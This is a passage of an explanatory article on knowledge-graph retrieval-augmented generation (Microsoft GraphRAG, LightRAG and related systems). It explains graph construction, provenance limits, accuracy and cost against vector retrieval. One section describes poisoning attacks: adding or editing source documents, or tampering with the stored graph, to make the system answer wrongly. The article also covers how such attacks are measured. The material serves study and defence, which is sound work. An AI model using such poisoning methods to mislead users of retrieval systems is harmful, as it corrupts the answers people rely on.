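# Knowledge-graph-based retrieval and its trustworthiness when the source documents are manipulated

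## How a knowledge graph is built from documents and used to answer questions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches material from an outside collection when a user asks a question, and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses that material to answer. Companies and researchers use RAG when the answer is in documents that weren't in the model's training data, or when the collection is too large for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Most RAG systems search the documents themselves. In graph-based retrieval, a language model processes the whole collection before anyone asks a question and extracts a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things named in the text (people, firms, places) and whose links are the connections stated between them. The system then answers questions from the graph.

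Supporters of knowledge-graph-based retrieval expect it to combine facts from different documents and to let readers trace an answer through the graph's links to its sources. Both benefits depend on what the language model extracted from the documents. Anyone who plants or alters source documents to make the system give wrong answers, which researchers call poisoning, also determines part of what the graph contains.

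### Vector retrieval

The ordinary form of RAG is vector retrieval. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the question. The system then fetches the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

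and pastes them into the prompt. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on inferring relations across several links, uses a plain version as its point of comparison: vectors of 1,536 numbers, the ten nearest documents as a numbered list in the prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the answer. Building such an index takes no call to a language model at all.

Provenance, the record of which document, chunk and processing step a statement came from, is simple here. The model receives the sources' original wording, and a reader who doubts the answer can read the same ten documents. Each sentence the model receives has a known origin, although the list of documents does not show which ones influenced the answer.

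Three invented documents, each short enough to fit in a single chunk, show where the method struggles. They will also illustrate the graph.

| Chunk | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Local newspaper | Halvard Engineering inspected Tessel Bridge in April 2021 and found no serious cracks. The bridge reopened in May. |
| B1 | Trade directory | Halvard Engineering employs forty people and surveys road bridges. The Northern Works Agency licensed it in 2018. |
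| C1 | The agency's website | The Northern Works Agency licenses inspection firms from its office in Port Ellery. It reviews every licence after five years. |

Suppose someone asks which agency licensed the firm that inspected Tessel Bridge. This is a multi-hop question because answering it requires joining two relations. Vector retrieval will find the newspaper story, which closely resembles the question. The directory entry contains the answer but never mentions the bridge, and the question never mentions Halvard. This does no harm when there are only three documents, but among thousands of directory entries for licensed firms, B1 may well miss the top ten.

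*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Microsoft GraphRAG, addresses another weakness: a handful of passages cannot answer questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper system that keeps the graph but drops one of Microsoft's later stages, which summarizes whole regions of the graph. Both programs are open source, and they work in much the same way up to that stage.

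### From text to triples

Both systems first split documents into chunks, short passages that the model reads one at a time. Edge and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each overlapping the next by 100. *Under the Covers With LightRAG*, Lee's code walkthrough written for the database company Neo4j, gives LightRAG's settings as 1,024 tokens per chunk and an overlap of 128. Chunk size affects what ends up in the graph. On a sample from HotpotQA, a standard set of multi-hop questions, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity mentions from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token ones. Both systems can compensate by prompting the model again and telling it that it missed many entities, a step known as gleaning.

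At this point the provenance is still complete, since every chunk carries an identifier and a pointer to its document. Later stages keep no finer unit of reference than the chunk. *Indexing Dataflow*, in Microsoft's documentation for the software, warns that larger chunks make less meaningful reference texts, since a pointer to a page helps less than a pointer to a paragraph.

Next, the model reads each chunk and lists the entities in it, each with a name, a type and a short description. It then lists the pairs of entities that have a clear relation, describes each relation, and scores its strength. LightRAG also asks for a few thematic keywords per relation. From the bridge documents a model might produce these triples, statements of the form entity, relation, entity:

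- Halvard Engineering – inspected – Tessel Bridge (from A1)
- Northern Works Agency – licensed – Halvard Engineering (from B1)
- Northern Works Agency – has its office in – Port Ellery (from C1)

The one-word labels are shorthand for free-text descriptions, which the model writes in its own words to relate two entities. Neither system requires a fixed vocabulary of relations. The descriptions can differ in meaning from the source text. Edge and colleagues call this step a form of abstractive summarization and note that a relation may not appear explicitly in the text. The LightRAG paper contains an example of such a difference, although Guo and colleagues present it as ordinary extraction. From a sentence about cardiologists who "assess symptoms to identify potential heart issues", the model derives the relation that cardiologists diagnose heart disease, omitting the word "potential".

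The system first loses source information at this step, because it saves the identifier of the chunk behind each extraction but not the sentence. The one exception in Microsoft GraphRAG is an optional table of claims (dated factual statements about an entity), where each row keeps a short string of the original text and the identifier of a single chunk. This table has the best sourcing in the system, but it is off by default because claim extraction generally needs prompt tuning to be useful.

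### Merging mentions

Each chunk has now yielded a small graph of its own, and the system must join them. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, write the step as a union: if Gᵢ is the graph from chunk i, and there are m chunks, then

G = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₘ.

The notation is tidy and hides two decisions: which mentions count as the same thing, and what happens to their descriptions.

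Microsoft GraphRAG merges entities that share a name and a type, and in the original experiments it matched names by exact string. LightRAG merges entities by name and gives the merged entity its most frequent type. In the bridge example, a path runs from the bridge to the agency only because A1 and B1 both write "Halvard Engineering", so the two mentions become one node. If the directory had written "Halvard Ltd", exact matching would have created two nodes and broken the path. Edge and colleagues say the system is generally resilient to duplicates because later steps tend to cluster them together and summarise them as a group. This helps more with questions about themes than with questions that depend on a path through one particular node.

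Microsoft GraphRAG also merges all relations with the same source and target, whatever they assert. If a second newspaper reported that Halvard had repaired Tessel Bridge, or had found dangerous cracks in it, that statement would be added to the existing link as another description. LightRAG also sorts each pair of names alphabetically before merging, so the link has no direction, and who inspected whom can be recovered only from the wording of the descriptions.

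Both systems weight a relation by adding up the strength scores that the model assigned to it, so a relation that scored 7 in one chunk and 5 in another has a weight of 12. A paraphrase of one source therefore adds weight just as a second independent source would. LightRAG discards a document whose text is identical to another's, but it doesn't filter out reworded copies.

Then comes the merged description, the text that an entity or relation carries after the system has combined every chunk that mentions it. In Microsoft GraphRAG a language model receives the whole list of descriptions and writes one short summary meant to capture all the distinct information in them. For Halvard the two inputs might read:

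- from A1: "Halvard Engineering inspected Tessel Bridge in April 2021 and found no serious cracks."
- from B1: "Halvard Engineering is a firm of forty people that surveys road bridges and holds a licence from the Northern Works Agency."

and the result:

> Halvard Engineering is a forty-person firm, licensed by the Northern Works Agency, that surveys road bridges. It found no serious cracks in Tessel Bridge in April 2021.
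>
> Source chunks: A1, B1

LightRAG summarises less often, so it preserves more of the original descriptions. In the version Lee describes, it joins an entity's descriptions with a separator and has a model summarise them only when there are more than six. Halvard's two descriptions would stay side by side. An entity that many documents mention gets a rewritten summary, as in Microsoft's system.

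### What the list of source chunks can and cannot tell

Both systems keep a list of source chunks for every entity. Microsoft's *Outputs*, which documents the stored tables, defines a column of chunk identifiers for entities and another for relations. LightRAG has an equivalent field and a second one for the names of the source files. Lee points out that the software never summarises these two fields, because they exist for traceability.

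The source list covers the whole entity, however, and doesn't show which chunks support each sentence of its description. Given the record "A1, B1", the clause "licensed by the Northern Works Agency" could have come from the newspaper, the directory, both, or neither, in which case the model inferred or invented it. A reader can check by opening both chunks, but with n chunks on the list, a sentence could rest on any of 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten chunks. LightRAG also joins description fragments without stating that their order matches the order of the chunks on the list. A false clause from a planted document therefore has the same source list as the true clauses around it. A controlled test on building regulations found that poisoned content reached answers through merged descriptions of this kind.

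For heavily documented entities, even the list may be incomplete. LightRAG's *Important Notes*, from October 2025, describes a new default cap of 300 chunk identifiers per entity or relation and 100 file names. When an entity reached the cap, the software dropped the oldest identifiers, though wording from those chunks may remain in the description. The current documentation, HKUDS's *LightRAG* (HKUDS is the project's account on the code-sharing site GitHub), gives the opposite default, under which the description stops changing once the entity passes the cap. Documents that arrive later can then no longer alter what the graph holds about that entity, so the early ones keep their influence.

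Several research systems build finer records. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) requires the model to quote the source for the subject, relation and object of every triple, and a conventional program then searches the text for those quotations. If the program cannot find one, it asks the model for a correction, and a quotation that stays missing does not count as exact evidence. *Semantic Bundling* (2026) pairs each triple with the summary sentence it best supports, so that a reader can click on a sentence and see the relations behind it. That pairing is a judgement of best fit, made after the summary exists. *XGraphRAG* (2025) offers a viewer for the merging step, which shows the original descriptions, the prompt and the merged text, and lets the reader click through to the source chunk of each original description. All three add components that the two standard systems lack.

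### Communities and their summaries

Microsoft GraphRAG, unlike LightRAG, then uses the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many links among themselves. The algorithm divides these into smaller communities until no further split is possible. A language model writes a report on each community. For the smallest communities, it works from the descriptions of entities and relations, which are added best-connected first until the context window is full. For larger communities whose descriptions would overflow the window, the software substitutes the shorter reports on their sub-communities. A top-level report can thus summarize other reports, which themselves summarize merged descriptions extracted from the documents. The three bridge documents would form one small community, with a report on bridge inspection and its licensing.

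One of the original test collections consisted of podcast transcripts totalling about a million tokens, split into 1,669 chunks. These chunks yielded 8,564 entities and 20,691 relations. The top level of the hierarchy had 34 community summaries totalling 26,657 tokens, so each summary covered about fifty chunks on average, in about one fortieth of their length.

The table of reports has no column for source chunks. To find a report's sources, a reader has to look up its community number in the separate table of communities, which lists every chunk represented in that community. A reader can also trace the key entities and relations that the report refers to, since each has its own chunk list. But a language model has rewritten the text at least twice between the original human-written sentence and the report.

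### From question to answer

Microsoft GraphRAG has two main ways of answering questions. Global search, for questions about the whole collection, shuffles the community summaries, divides them into batches, and has the model write a partial answer from each batch and score it from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The software discards partial answers that score zero, ranks the rest, and gives the model as many as will fit to write the final answer. Local search, for questions about particular things, starts from the entities whose descriptions most resemble the question, then collects their relations, the relevant community summaries and some of the original chunks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *GraphRAG under Fire* that local search prioritizes relations attached to well-connected entities, so an obscure entity with a single link is unlikely to influence the answer.

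LightRAG has the model extract two sets of keywords from the question, one specific and one thematic. It uses vector similarity to match the specific keywords to entities and the thematic ones to relations, then adds the immediate neighbours of what it finds. Neo4j's *Under the Covers With LightRAG* shows that each retrieved relation includes its description, keywords, weight and list of source chunks. The comparison of systems in *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that the model that writes the answer also receives chunks of the original text. In "mix" mode, now the default, LightRAG runs ordinary vector retrieval alongside the graph search and merges the results, so its answers now rarely come from the graph alone.

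For the question about Tessel Bridge the graph supplies this path:

Tessel Bridge ← inspected (A1) – Halvard Engineering ← licensed (B1) – Northern Works Agency

The system finds the bridge by name, moves to its neighbour Halvard, and then to the agency. With sources on both links, this path provides the traceability that the graph's supporters have in mind. But the model may never use the second link, because Halvard's merged description already names the agency and enters the prompt as soon as the system retrieves Halvard. Both routes give the same answer, but following the links gives one source chunk per step, while the merged description has a pooled list of sources. Citation faithfulness is whether a cited source influenced the answer or is merely consistent with it. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) found that entities a system visited but did not cite can also shape its answers.

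### What an attacker can reach

Attackers differ first in what they can access or change. The weakest can only add documents. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who can append text to the collection but cannot read the existing documents, inspect the graph, or change the software. Such attackers must guess the relevant relations from the questions they are targeting. Any system that takes in public web pages or outside submissions is open to this kind of attack. In the example, the attacker adds a fourth document that names a different firm as the inspector of Tessel Bridge.

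Wen and colleagues consider an attacker who only edits existing text, changing a few words in sources that people trust, such as Wikipedia pages. The attacker knows how graph-based retrieval works in general but has no access to the finished graph. In the newspaper example, this attacker would change one name in the story.

Whether a false statement comes from an added document or an edited one, the provenance in the graph correctly identifies the chunk that contained it. A careful reader might distrust an added document on sight, but an edited article is still attributed to the same reputable newspaper, and only a comparison with an earlier copy would reveal the change.

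A third kind of attacker changes the stored graph directly. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, tamper with summaries, links and precomputed scores after indexing. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, delete triples from the graph assembled for a question and also reword the question. Such attacks require an insider or a compromised database and leave the documents untouched, so they are a problem of access control more than of manipulated sources.

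### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attack reached its goal, and the goal varies. Liang and colleagues use two versions. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer counts as a success:

attack success rate = (attacked questions with a wrong answer) / (all attacked questions).

A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. Park and colleagues count a success only when the system answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

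The differences between these success rates are large enough to mislead. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before poisoning and 50 after, and the 20 questions it originally got wrong are still wrong. If 25 of the 50 wrong answers are the ones the attacker wanted, the untargeted rate is 50%, the before-and-after rate is 30%, and the targeted rate is 25%. The untargeted formula counts the system's ordinary mistakes as attack successes, so a weak system looks vulnerable even when nobody has attacked it. Read literally, it also counts a refusal to answer as a success, since a refusal does not match the correct answer.

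Two other figures, clean accuracy and the refusal rate, help prevent misreading. Clean accuracy is accuracy on questions or documents that no one has attacked. It shows whether a defence harms ordinary use, and whether an attack affects only its targets or degrades everything, which the operators would be more likely to notice. The refusal rate is the share of questions the system declines to answer. A defence that makes the system refuse whenever two sources disagree can bring the targeted success rate close to zero, but it also leaves users without an answer wherever honest documents conflict.

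## Accuracy on honest documents: graph retrieval compared with vector retrieval

The claim that a knowledge graph improves answers goes back to an experiment at Microsoft in April 2024. Edge and colleagues took two collections, a million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news articles, and asked questions that require an overview of the whole collection. From a short description of each collection, a language model generated five kinds of user, five tasks per user, and five questions per task, for a total of 125 questions per collection. For instance, a technology journalist might ask how the podcast's guests perceive the impact of privacy laws.

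Questions like that have no answer key, so the researchers had a language model read two systems' answers and choose the better one. It judged comprehensiveness (how much detail the answer gives on all parts of the question), diversity (how many perspectives it offers) and two other qualities, and the researchers ran each comparison five times. They compared vector retrieval with five methods that drew on the whole collection. Four of these used community summaries, from the broadest level to the most detailed. The fifth applied the same batch-by-batch summarizing to the original text, without a graph. The five methods beat vector retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72 to 83% of comparisons on the podcasts and 72 to 80% on the news. On diversity, they won 75 to 82% of comparisons on the podcasts and 62 to 71% on the news. Vector retrieval gave more direct answers.

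These percentages measure preference, not correctness. The judge had the question and the two answers but not the podcasts, so it couldn't check whether a detail came from them or was invented. Edge and colleagues also counted the distinct factual claims in each answer. On the news articles, answers from vector retrieval averaged 25 claims, and graph-based answers averaged 32 to 34. But the count includes false claims as well as true ones, and the researchers wrote that comparing fabrication rates would strengthen their analysis.

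The method without a graph averaged 33 claims per answer on the news, and its claim counts showed no statistically significant difference from those of the graph-based methods on either collection. The judge mildly preferred some of the community summaries, with win rates of 57% on the podcasts and 64% on the news for the best levels. Most of the advantage over vector retrieval therefore seems to come from covering the whole collection. With the graph, answering from the top-level summaries took over 97% fewer tokens per question than working through the source text.

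### Correcting the judge

Guo and colleagues evaluated LightRAG with the same kind of judge and similar invented questions, and reported that it beat vector retrieval on 66.7% of questions about agriculture textbooks. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this judging procedure in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* by having GPT-4o-mini compare two sets of answers that were both generated by LightRAG. One set won by 90% to 10%. Its answers were longer and came first in the prompt, and the judge compared them only once. One set also beat the other when each of four other language models was the judge.

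Zeng and colleagues then examined the causes separately. Swapping the order of two answers could shift win rates by more than 30 points. When they balanced the order, a length difference of 25 tokens between answers of about 200 tokens still produced a gap of over 50 points. When they controlled for both order and length, repeating one comparison five times gave two wins for each side and a tie.

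Their corrected procedure scores each pair of answers in both orders, has the system that gave the shorter answer write a new one as long as the other, allows ties, and repeats the comparison 25 times. They also replaced the questions. The older method has a model write questions from the openings and endings of documents. For a Harry Potter novel, it had produced a question about quantitative methods of predicting box-office success. The new questions start from an entity, a relation or a larger region of a knowledge graph, and the matching source text. Forty readers rated how well the book could answer each question, and the new questions averaged 4.40 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the old ones.

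Under this procedure, LightRAG beat vector retrieval on 39.06% of the questions about the agriculture textbooks. Vector retrieval won more often, but not on all the remaining questions, since more than a fifth of the questions in most comparisons were ties. Across three textbook collections, FastGraphRAG, which ranks retrieved entities and relations by their position in the graph, did best, followed by Microsoft GraphRAG, vector retrieval and LightRAG. Every margin was below 8 points except those of FastGraphRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG over LightRAG. The advantage of graph retrieval generally grew with the size of the collection, which ranged from 6 to 143 megabytes.

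The fall from 66.7% to 39.06% cannot be attributed to judge bias alone, because the questions and the treatment of ties changed along with the judging. Matching answer lengths also forces a system that answered a simple question in one sentence to pad its answer. The scores still depend on a language model's judgment.

More recent LLM judges are also influenced by the order in which they see the summaries, though less strongly. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.4 compare summaries of meetings. GPT-4o rated the summary from Microsoft GraphRAG's local search as more comprehensive in 97% of cases when it came first and in 12% when it came second. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 12%. A win rate measured in only one order can therefore favor either method.

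### Questions about a single fact

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. Han and colleagues tested vector retrieval and several graph-based systems on the same documents, using the same chunks and the same models to write the answers. One test set, Natural Questions, consists of questions that people typed into Google, most of which require one fact from Wikipedia. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the reference answer. With Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers, vector retrieval scored 68.2, Microsoft GraphRAG's local search 65.4, and its global search 55.1.

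The weakest system used only the triples from a simpler knowledge graph and scored 28.5, largely because the model that built the graph had left out many of the answers. Han and colleagues found only 65.5% of the correct answers among the graph's entities for Natural Questions and 65.8% for HotpotQA, even though nobody had tampered with the documents. Retrieval then missed some of the answers that were in the graph. The retrieved triples contained the answer for 32% of the questions, compared with 87% for the chunks from vector retrieval.

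Extraction happens before anyone has asked a question, so it can leave out facts that a later question needs. A model reading the newspaper story about Tessel Bridge may record that Halvard Engineering inspected the bridge but leave out the month. If a user later asks when the inspection took place, the triple doesn't contain the answer, while vector retrieval finds the original sentence with "April 2021" in it. Results on NovelQA, a set of hand-written questions about full-length books, fit this explanation. Vector retrieval answered 61% of the detail questions correctly and local search 51%, again with the 70B model.

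The introduction to *When to use Graphs in RAG* describes the deficit as much larger, crediting Han and colleagues with the finding that graph-based retrieval is 13.4% less accurate on Natural Questions and 16.6% less accurate on time-sensitive questions. Neither description matches Han and colleagues' published results. Both gaps appear there, but they are in precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference) and belong to global search, which isn't meant for single facts. The 13.4-point gap is on Natural Questions, where local search trails vector retrieval by less than three F1 points. The 16.6-point gap is on HotpotQA, whose questions have no particular connection with time. On the questions that do concern time, which ask about the order of events in the news, local search did considerably better than vector retrieval.

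The paper's own experiments are more useful than that citation. They use novels from the nineteenth century or earlier and a set of medical guidelines, with questions at four levels of difficulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The accuracy score combines similarity to a reference answer with factual agreement. The table shows accuracy in percent for the first three levels. The vector system includes a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance.

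| System | Novels: fact | Novels: reasoning | Novels: summary | Guidelines: fact | Guidelines: reasoning | Guidelines: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval | 60.9 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 64.7 | 58.6 | 65.8 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 64.4 | 38.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 63.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 63.1 |

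LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 score within about two points of vector retrieval on single-fact questions. Microsoft GraphRAG scores far lower, especially on the guidelines, where the material it retrieved contained only 38% of the evidence needed for these questions. HippoRAG 2 uses its graph mainly to find passages. It starts from the entities and facts that match the question, spreads scores along the links, and gives the model the highest-ranking original passages.

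### Questions that join several facts

Links should help most with multi-hop questions, such as the one about Tessel Bridge and the licensing agency. Consistent with this, all three graph-based systems scored six to ten points higher than vector retrieval in the reasoning columns for the novels. For those questions, LightRAG retrieved 86% of the necessary evidence and vector retrieval 64%. But LightRAG also retrieved far more irrelevant material, because every matching entity brings in its neighbours. Its material scored 37 for relevance, against 82 for vector retrieval.

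The questions may somewhat favour graph retrieval. The researchers first turned the texts into structured networks of concepts and then wrote questions from parts of those networks, so each question follows connections that a model had already extracted. Zeng and colleagues produced their questions in a similar way, but they also supplied source text to limit this bias.

Han and colleagues used question sets that others had written and found a smaller lead for the graph. With the larger model, local search scored 64.6 on a thousand difficult HotpotQA questions, and vector retrieval scored 63.9. On the multi-hop questions in NovelQA, vector retrieval led slightly, 48.5% to 46.7%. The graph had its clearest advantage on MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,556 questions about news articles whose evidence is spread over two to four documents.

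Even there, much of the advantage arose because local search gave the model 9,770 tokens of material per question, while vector retrieval gave it only 3,631. Han and colleagues repeated the test, giving vector retrieval enough extra chunks to make the two amounts comparable. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, in percent, for four arrangements; the last two differ in the model that built the graph.

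| Question type | Vector, 10 chunks | Vector, as many tokens as the graph | Local search, graph by GPT-4o-mini | Local search, graph by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify something from several articles | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| Compare | 56.3 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| Order in time | 25.7 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 58.5 |
| No answer in the documents | 91.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 75.1 |

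The graph's overall lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 0.2 when both methods use the same amount of text. A lead of about five points remains on questions about time, which require combining dated events from separate articles. A descriptive link or summary in the graph may already connect those events.

A better extractor helps more than the graph structure alone. When GPT-4o built the graph, accuracy rose to 75.1%, four points above vector retrieval with the larger text allowance. This gain depended on the model that wrote the answers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the GPT-4o graph did no better overall than the cheaper one (68.7% against 69.0%).

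The correct response to the questions in the table's fourth row is to say that the documents do not contain enough information. The better graph made the model worse at this, and global search was far worse, answering only 14% of them correctly. A collection of plausible, related descriptions seems to encourage the model to answer anyway. The same tendency could account for part of the graph's success on questions about time, many of which have only two possible answers, such as "before" or "after". Vector retrieval scored 25.7% on these questions, well below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the model often declined to answer. This remains a conjecture because the published accuracy figures don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

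### Questions about a whole collection

Using their corrected judge, Zeng and colleagues found that vector retrieval, which is limited to a handful of passages, did much worse on questions about large regions of the graph than on questions about single entities or relations. In the largest collection, the graph-based systems, even LightRAG, gave more comprehensive answers than vector retrieval.

Han and colleagues got a different result when they measured how closely each system's summaries matched human-written ones on four sets of meetings and stories. Global search did worst or nearly worst on all four. ODSum-story requires a model to draw on several stories. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the summaries for that set, global search scored 5.5 for matching word pairs, compared with 9.8 for vector retrieval and 8.5 for local search. GPT-5.4 also judged the meeting summaries, and rated global search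 more comprehensive than vector retrieval in only 3% of cases, averaged over both orders of presenting the summaries.

That is close to the reverse of Microsoft's original finding, mostly because of the questions. They concern a particular person's role or a particular event, even when the answer runs to a paragraph, and a summary of summaries has lost that level of detail. GPT-5.4 gave global search a small advantage in diversity, 57% on the meetings, but its instructions defined diversity partly as freedom from regional bias, which Edge and colleagues had not asked their judge to assess.

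For questions about a whole collection, the evidence for graph retrieval consists of judges' preferences and counts of claims. A reader who wants the main themes of a thousand news articles can reasonably expect a fuller answer from community summaries than from ten retrieved passages, but none of these experiments measured whether that answer is also more accurate.

### Using the graph and the text together

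The two methods fail on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, with the 8B model, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only by the graph-based system and another 11.6% only by vector retrieval. Han and colleagues tried two ways of using this difference. In the first, a language model classifies each question and sends factual ones to vector retrieval and those that require reasoning to the graph. In the second, the model receives the material both systems retrieve for every question. With the 70B model, sorting the questions improved on the better single method by 1.1%, and combining the material improved on it by 6.4%. Combining takes more computation because both systems run for every question. It also gives the model more text, which by itself raised accuracy in the test with equal amounts of text. For the summaries, combining did about as well as vector retrieval alone.

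The accuracy of graph retrieval can depend heavily on keeping the original text with the graph. In *Ontology Learning and Knowledge Graph Construction*, da Cruz, Tavares and Belo (2025) tested six systems with twenty questions on a single document, a grant application by their own company. Vector retrieval answered 12 correctly and Microsoft GraphRAG 18. They also built two graphs, each using an ontology (a fixed list of permitted types of entity and relation). One ontology came from the text and the other from the company's database. Without the source chunks, these graphs gave 3 and 4 correct answers. With the chunks attached, both gave 18.

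A test on twenty questions about one document can't establish that graphs beat vector retrieval in general, and the systems differed in more than the graph. The comparison within each pair is more persuasive because only the chunks changed. The graphs without text also produced four or five false answers each, while vector retrieval produced no false answers and four "I don't know" responses. Han and colleagues also found that attaching source text to the bare triples raised the score on Natural Questions from 28.5 to 53.9. HippoRAG 2's results are consistent with this. A graph is a poor replacement for the documents but a better way to find the right passages in them. LightRAG partly takes this approach by combining graph and vector search by default.

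### What the graph costs

Extracting a graph makes indexing much slower. Han and colleagues measured 135 seconds to index MultiHop-RAG for vector retrieval and 5,560 seconds, about an hour and a half, for Microsoft GraphRAG. The original podcast graph took 281 minutes to build in 2024. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that indexing a million tokens of text with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the extractor cost $13.19 for Microsoft GraphRAG and $2.85 for HippoRAG 2. LinearRAG had no model fees because it finds entities with lightweight software and doesn't extract relations.

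The work of building an index can be spread over thousands of questions if the collection is stable, but asking more questions doesn't reduce the tokens needed to answer each one. Zeng and colleagues measured about 4,200 tokens per question with vector retrieval, 19,650 with LightRAG and 326,200 with Microsoft GraphRAG, which uses so many because it calls the model repeatedly. *When to use Graphs in RAG* reports 331,000 tokens for Microsoft's global search and about 100,000 for LightRAG, so LightRAG's token use evidently depends a good deal on its settings and the documents. HippoRAG 2 gave the answering model about 1,000 tokens, hardly more than vector retrieval did.

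That last figure excludes the work done before the answer is generated. Han and colleagues counted all tokens from indexing to answer on LoCoMo, which tests memory of long conversations. HippoRAG 2 used 17.4 million tokens, compared with 4.9 million for vector retrieval, mostly because it also calls a language model during retrieval. Its overall score was 0.525, compared with 0.511 for vector retrieval.

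Graph retrieval can be faster or slower than vector retrieval, depending on the system. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, FastGraphRAG took 8.8 seconds per question, vector retrieval took 11.6, and Microsoft GraphRAG took 25.8.

### Agents that search more than once

In all the comparisons so far, the system could retrieve only once. *A-RAG* (2026) argues that this limits both graph-based and vector retrieval, because a model that receives insufficient material cannot retrieve more. An agent is a language model that decides when to search and what to search for, so it can search again when it needs to. Asked which agency licensed the firm that inspected Tessel Bridge, an agent could first search for the inspection, find the name Halvard Engineering in the newspaper story, and then search for Halvard's licence. These two ordinary vector searches would follow the same connection that a graph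 stores in advance.

Fan and colleagues tested whether this makes the graph unnecessary. They connected several agents to vector retrieval and to five graph-based systems, and used small Qwen2.5 models for the reasoning. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. On HotpotQA, accuracy with vector retrieval rose from 19% with a single search to 38% with GraphSearch, an agent that breaks the question into parts and checks the evidence for each. On MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop set, the same agent lowered accuracy from 21% to 13%.

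With a single search, the best graph-based system led vector retrieval by an average of 27 points on three multi-hop datasets. Fan and colleagues report that the average lead narrowed to 26.6 points with agents that need no extra training. The lead was about 22 points with one of the two agents, Search-o1, and about 32 with the other, GraphSearch.

These leads are also much larger than any Han and colleagues found, probably because the two methods searched different documents. Vector retrieval searched a 2018 copy of all of Wikipedia. The graph-based systems searched graphs built from the passages that come with the test questions, a far smaller collection which the test makers had chosen to include the evidence. When Han and colleagues ran both methods on the same documents, the difference on HotpotQA was less than two points. The experiment shows that a well-designed agent can double the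 accuracy of vector retrieval on some multi-hop questions, but it cannot show how much a graph would add for that agent, because the documents changed along with the retrieval method.

Other work from 2026 moves toward combining text and graph retrieval. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, set up nine arrangements for semi-structured knowledge bases, which combine text with structured records. These included plain vector retrieval, retrieval from both text and graph, and agents that plan several steps and can use a graph. The researchers' method of managing what the agent keeps in its context reduced token use, one of the main practical objections to graphs, by 19 to 53%.

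Long contexts weaken the case for both kinds of retrieval, since a model that can read an entire collection needs no index to search it. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who compared retrieval methods on LongBench-v2, a test of reasoning over long texts. The graph method HippoRAG 2 scored 40.3% against 35.1% for vector retrieval when the evidence came from several documents, and 33.8% against 37.5% when it came from one. They did not test a model that read everything directly. Edge and colleagues tested a method that covered all the text in batches, and it matched the graph method on the number of claims.

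The models that wrote the answers in these studies are also far behind the leading models of late 2026. Han and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Fan and colleagues used Qwen2.5, and two of the other evaluations used GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models could change the comparison in either direction. They extract more complete graphs, which the experiment with GPT-4o suggests matters, but they are also better at working out connections from plain text. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the graph's average lead fell from 14.7 points to 9.8 when agents trained to search used a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, but only from 7.8 to 7.2 when an untrained agent used one with 32 billion instead of 7 billion.

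## What a citation from a graph-based answer shows

The accuracy tests in the previous section compared answers with an answer key or with each other. A person with a real question has no key and must judge an answer by its sources. Suppose a graph-based system answers that the Northern Works Agency licensed the firm that inspected Tessel Bridge, and cites chunks A1 and B1. Four questions about this answer each need their own check, though a reader could think the citations settle them.

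| Question | How to check | How the citation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the document and the chunk. | The answer cites a chunk B4, and the directory has no such chunk. |
| Does it contain the statement? | Read the chunk. | The answer cites only A1 for the licence, which the newspaper story never mentions. |
| Did it influence the answer? | Change or remove the chunk and ask again. | The model remembers the licence from its training data and adds B1 because it agrees. |
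| Is the statement true? | Consult independent evidence. | The directory names the wrong agency, and the system repeats the mistake. |

A citation can pass every check except the last one, which is whether the cited statement is true. Suppose someone replaces Halvard Engineering in the newspaper story with another invented firm, Ostrand Surveys. When asked who inspected the bridge, the system answers Ostrand Surveys and cites A1. The chunk exists and contains the statement. It also influenced the answer, which changes back to Halvard if an operator restores the original name and asks again. But Ostrand Surveys is the wrong answer, and only evidence from outside the chunk could reveal that.

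### Citing a source without using it

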